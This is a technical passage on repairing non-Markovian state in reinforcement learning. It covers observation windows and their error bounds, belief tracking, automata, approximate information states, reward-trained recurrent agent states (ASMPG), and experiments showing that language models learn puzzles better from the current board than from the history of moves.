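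Random actions work well when the missing experiment is short. In the four small environments, Murjani and Patel found that designed experiments were no better than choosing actions uniformly at random. They then tested corridors in which the agent must walk through a series of rooms and take the informative action in the last one. With eight rooms, a random sequence of eight actions separates the models with probability 1/256. Over 25 trajectories, random exploration typically multiplied the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.5, while a scripted walk multiplied them by about 10¹⁵.

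If nobody knows the script, the agent can first go to a state it already knows how to reach and act randomly from there. With eight rooms, this raised the chance of separating the models from 0.4% to about 12%. The online algorithm of Ronca and colleagues similarly follows a learned policy through the part of the automaton it has already identified, then acts uniformly at random for the rest of the episode.

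Taking the neglected action too often can make the data less informative. The cheat bandit gives its highest reward only after the agent pulls arm 1 and then arm 2. The chance of telling the two models apart grows as the probability of pulling arm 2 rises from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as that probability rises to 1, because an agent that always pulls arm 2 never pulls arm 1. New data should therefore mix the neglected action with the actions already in the log.

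When new experiments are too expensive or dangerous, the log can still help in choosing among a limited set of policies. This is possible because models that are equivalent under the behaviour policy make the same predictions for any policy that takes only actions the behaviour policy could have taken after the same history. The freight planner could therefore use the records to evaluate avoiding the lane for two periods instead of one, but not returning to it immediately.

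## Choosing a state that repairs the violation

Once good evidence shows that history matters, the designer has to decide what to add to the state. The common repairs, roughly from simplest to most demanding, are adding the missing variable, stacking recent observations and actions, tracking a belief, learning an automaton, and training a recurrent network. It makes sense to try the simpler repairs first, because the later ones generally need more data or a better model and their results are harder to check.

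### Adding the missing variable

If the designer knows what the observations leave out, the best repair is usually to measure it. Adding a moisture sensor to the delivery robot only doubles the number of states, and the usual guarantees for MDPs apply again. Sometimes the system already has the missing variable, such as the date or the last command sent to a slow motor.

The variable must be available when the agent acts. A hospital log might list a blood test result at the time the sample was taken, although the doctor saw it six hours later. A policy trained on that log would rely on results it won't yet have when it is used.

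### Stacking recent observations and actions

A window of recent observations and actions is the next thing to try, and the statistical tests described earlier can help choose its length. But most processes with hidden states have no finite order, so the designer also needs to know how much a window that is too short will hurt performance.

*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) gave the first explicit rate at which this loss shrinks as the window grows. The result held only for some discount factors and, strictly speaking, required the agent to know its belief. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) removed both restrictions and proved that Q-learning on windows converges to a policy with a bounded loss.

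An agent could compute its current belief from its belief just before the window began and the contents of the window. An agent with only the window lacks that earlier belief, and Q-learning in effect replaces it with a fixed guess, the long-run distribution of the hidden state during exploration. The loss from using the window instead of the belief therefore depends on how much of the error in that guess remains after the updates inside the window. The filter (the rule that updates the belief) is stable if that error shrinks to zero as the window grows.

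Kara and Yüksel bound the surviving error with a measure of overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no outcomes. Let δ_T be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and δ_O the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Define

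α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

If α is below 1, a window with N past steps and the current observation has an expected extra cost of at most

4Cαᴺ / (1 − γ)²

where C is the largest possible cost of one step. The bound counts only costs after the first N steps, when the window is full, so it says little about short episodes.

In one of their examples, a machine is either working or broken, with δ_T = 0.5 and δ_O = 0.6, so α = 0.7. With γ = 0.8 and C = 4, the bound is 400 · 0.7ᴺ. The total cost can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when N is at least 9, and it guarantees a loss below 1 only when N is at least 17. With two observations and two actions, there are about 34 billion windows of length 17. In practice, much shorter windows can be enough. In two other versions of the machine, α was above 1 and the bound didn't apply, but the loss still fell as the window grew.

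*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) adds two other conditions under which the loss falls geometrically as the window gets longer. The first uses a distance between beliefs that depends on how far apart they place the hidden state, so being slightly wrong about a position counts as a small error. The second requires the transitions to mix the hidden states thoroughly, and its bound holds for every sequence of observations, not only on average.

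Old observations can lose their influence because the hidden state changes or because new observations reveal it again. The lamp that shows the correct colour 80% of the time is an example of the second case. The goal never moves, so δ_T = 0 and α is at least 1, but a majority vote over the last 11 flashes is right 98.8% of the time.

In the T-maze without a lamp, neither happens. A difference in belief at the first square lasts until the junction, so lengthening the window doesn't help until it includes the first square.

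### What a longer window costs

Suppose a log has 100,000 steps, with 4 possible observations and 2 actions, and visits are spread evenly. With a window of two observations and the action between them, the log contains about 1,560 examples of each combination of window and next action. With five observations and the four actions between them, it contains about 3. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average reward rises from 0.025 to 0.57. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will then often pick one whose estimate is high only by chance.

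For Q-learning with step sizes that shrink as 1/k, Kara and Yüksel cite a bound on the number of samples that grows exponentially with the window length. With two observations, two actions and γ = 0.8, each step added to the window multiplies the bound by 1,024. Better step sizes reduce this factor, but the designer still has to balance two errors. A longer window brings the learning target closer to the true optimum but makes that target harder to learn.

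### Tracking a belief when there is a model

If the designer has a model of the hidden states, the agent can track a belief instead. With 1,000 hidden states, each update takes about a million multiplications, which is easy for a computer.

Choosing actions is harder because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. One option is to round them to a finite set. Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning on rounded beliefs can come close to the optimum under milder conditions than Q-learning on windows. With rounded beliefs, the influence of the initial belief must eventually fade, but it need not do so at a uniform geometric rate.

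A stable filter corrects a wrong initial belief, but it can't correct errors in its model. Suppose the delivery robot's model has slip rates of 10% on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, but the robot's wheels have worn and it now slips on 30% of its moves on dry floors. Each slip multiplies the odds of "wet" by 5, and each normal move multiplies them by 0.56. At the new slip rate, the slips outweigh the normal moves, so the robot will usually conclude that a dry floor is wet. A designer who doesn't trust the model may do better with a window of recent history.

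### Learning an automaton

An automaton is a good choice when a few distinct events matter for a long time, as in the T-maze. If the designer knows which events matter, the automaton is easy to write by hand, as with reward machines. Learning one is harder, especially from noisy data or a log in which the events have no visible consequences. If evidence builds up gradually, as with the lamp, an automaton can only approximate the belief.

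### Recurrent agent states and what they should predict

When the designer has neither a model nor a short list of events, the agent can learn its own summary. A recurrent network computes

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where z is the agent state and training sets the parameters of f. The summary has a fixed size and can in principle carry a cue indefinitely, although training often fails to find such a solution when the delay is long. The designer also has to choose what to train f for.

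Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, give conditions for a good summary. An approximate information state must predict the expected reward and its own next value almost as well as the full history does. For every history and action,

| E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] − r̂(zₜ, aₜ) | ≤ ε

distance( Pr(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), P̂(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ δ

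where r̂ and P̂ are predictions made from the summary alone. They allow several distances. With total variation, the policy that is optimal for r̂ and P̂ loses at most

2(ε + γδS) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best history-dependent policy. Here S is the difference between the largest and smallest optimal values in the summary's model.

At each step, the reward prediction is off by at most ε, and the forecast error changes the expected next value by at most δS. Summing these errors over time with discounting gives the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound. The factor of 2 appears because the model's value estimates may be too low for the best policy and too high for the policy chosen using the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and both errors are 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. If both errors are zero, the summary is an exact information state and the loss is zero.

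These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the T-maze, the starting colour and the current observation are enough to act optimally, but not to predict when the junction comes next. Any single forecast is off by at least 0.5 from either "certainly corridor" or "certainly junction", so δ is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 9, although the agent can earn at most 1.

### Training the agent state for reward

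*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) trains the summary to increase the return instead of training it to predict. Its algorithm, Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient (ASMPG), treats each agent-state update as a random choice, like the choice of action. After each episode, it finds the parameter change for each step that would have made the chosen agent state and action more likely. It multiplies each change by the total reward from that step onward and adds up the results. Memory updates that tend to precede high rewards therefore become more common. Like the policy gradients described earlier, this estimate is unbiased even without the Markov property.

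Under smoothness conditions on the policy, the average squared size of the gradient over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. For episodes of length H, the leading term of the bound grows roughly as H^3.5, so doubling the length requires about 128 times as many updates for the same guarantee. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the gradient goes to zero with probability 1.

A zero gradient doesn't mean that the policy is good. Suppose an agent in the T-maze has one bit of memory. It sets the bit to 1 with probability ½ + x after blue and ½ − x after red, and turns up with probability ½ + y if the bit is 1 and ½ − y if it is 0. Its expected reward is

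½ + 2xy

At x = y = 0, the bit carries no information and the agent ignores it. Changing either x or y alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the best policy earns twice as much. Noise in the gradient estimates will usually push the agent away from this point, but learning is slow near it.

The experiments compared ASMPG with two versions of the approximate information state method, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, which measure prediction errors differently. Each agent trained for 1 million steps, with ten runs per method.

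| Environment | What the agent can't see | Number of ASMPG agent states |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseMaze | Which of 11 positions it is in; it sees only 7 distinct observations | 8 |
| HallwayNavigation | Its position; it sees only the adjacent walls | 8 |
| HealthcareTreatment | Accumulated toxicity and resistance to treatment | 3 |
| MachineRepair | Wear on the machine | 8 |
| VelocityOnlyCartPole | The cart's position and the pole's angle | 4 |

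In all five environments, ASMPG had better learning curves and the highest median when each run was scored by its best evaluation during training. Taking the best of about 100 evaluations favours methods whose results fluctuate, and ASMPG's fluctuated more in the navigation tasks. The AIS methods used standard settings, and the dimension of their summaries was limited to the number of ASMPG's agent states. These choices may not suit the AIS methods. ASMPG was not compared with an ordinary recurrent agent such as recurrent PPO.

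Velicheti and colleagues also choose the update rule by its measured return, but search for it in a separate loop around Q-learning. For POMDPs, they prove that adjusting the rule by comparing two nearby versions leads to a point where the gradient is zero. If the rule is a mixture of fixed rules, a search that fits a statistical model to all earlier results eventually finds the best mixture. Comparing two versions requires two full runs of Q-learning, so this is practical only when the rule has few parameters.

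### Prediction or reward as the target

Training the network to predict observations gives it a learning signal at every step, even if rewards are rare. This training can use old logs, whereas ASMPG needs new episodes from the current policy after each update. A summary that predicts observations well may also remain useful if the designer later changes the reward.

The disadvantage is that prediction can waste memory. A parcel-sorting robot trained to predict camera images will learn to track the clouds outside the window, and if its memory is limited, this may displace information the robot needs for sorting. By definition, an approximate information state has to predict only the reward and its own next value, but in practice these methods usually train it to predict the next observation.

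Training for reward avoids that problem, but its gradient estimates are noisy. A critic would reduce the noise but would need to estimate values for whole histories. The ASMPG paper leaves this to future work.

A network can learn from prediction errors and rewards together, and Allen and colleagues' penalty on the λ-discrepancy adds a training target aimed at information that affects values. Prediction is the more practical starting point when only logged data is available or rewards are rare. The case for training on reward is stronger when a simulator takes little compute to run and memory is tightly limited.

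### Language models and long histories

When a language model can read its entire interaction, its state is Markovian but grows with every token. If the system drops old text to save space, the state holds only a window of recent text and may no longer be Markovian. For example, the meaning of a user's "yes" depends on the question it answers, so a model that no longer has the question can't tell what the user meant.

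Even a complete history can be a poor state to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* shows this with small neural networks on a combination lock that needs ten correct actions. A network given its position in the lock learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one given its past actions hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

The paper then reports on two small language models trained on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with numbers that satisfy inequality signs). The models chose one move at a time and received a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle. Their input was either the starting board and all moves so far, only the current board, or every board and move so far. The boards came from the real puzzle during training, but in testing a separate model predicted each new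 board from the previous board and the move. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts, out of 128 per puzzle.

| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
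| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

On puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 31.6% of Sokoban attempts and 42.6% of Futoshiki attempts when given the current board, but in none when given the starting board and the moves made.

All three inputs are Markovian, since the starting board and the moves determine the current board. The first group had to reconstruct the current board from its input. The third group had both the current board and the history, but did worse than the second in all six comparisons in the table. This is direct evidence that redundant memory can make learning harder.

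Part of the gap arose because the models had trouble finding any solution to learn from. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models how good each move was. Qwen3-4B then scored 54.8% on Futoshiki when given moves and 64.8% when given boards, a much smaller gap. This experiment also skipped the initial supervised training, so the two aren't exactly comparable.

The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, because otherwise they often worked out future boards in the text. A model that can reason at length may therefore need less help from an explicit state. And puzzles have an obvious state, whereas the designer of a coding agent has to decide which files, test results and earlier decisions to keep.

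Predicting the state introduces errors. The paper proves that if the board predictor is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and rewards are at most 1 per step, these errors add at most 2H³ε to the loss over H steps. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 16 out of a possible 20. This is very loose, since the chance of any error in 20 steps is only about 2%.

### Rechecking the repaired state

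The tests used on the original observations also work on the repaired state. The analyst replaces each observation with the new state z and checks whether older history improves the forecast of the next z and the reward. Both targets are necessary because a summary that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but usually fails to predict the reward.

The check should use a new log from the repaired agent that includes some random actions, because the new policy may reach situations that the old one avoided. Passing the test on the old log gives little evidence about those situations.

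An agent whose state fails the test may not need more memory. The T-maze agent that remembers only the colour fails the test, although it already acts optimally. The designer should therefore also train an agent with a larger state and see whether its return improves. If it doesn't, even when the two agents are tuned separately, the smaller state is the better choice. It's also worth removing parts of the state one at a time and retraining, since a variable that seemed necessary before the repair may now be redundant.

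Comparing many candidate states also makes the best one look better than it is. If ten windows are equally good and each measured return has a standard error of 1, the highest measured return will be about 1.5 above the true return. The designer should rerun the winner with new random seeds before relying on its measured return.
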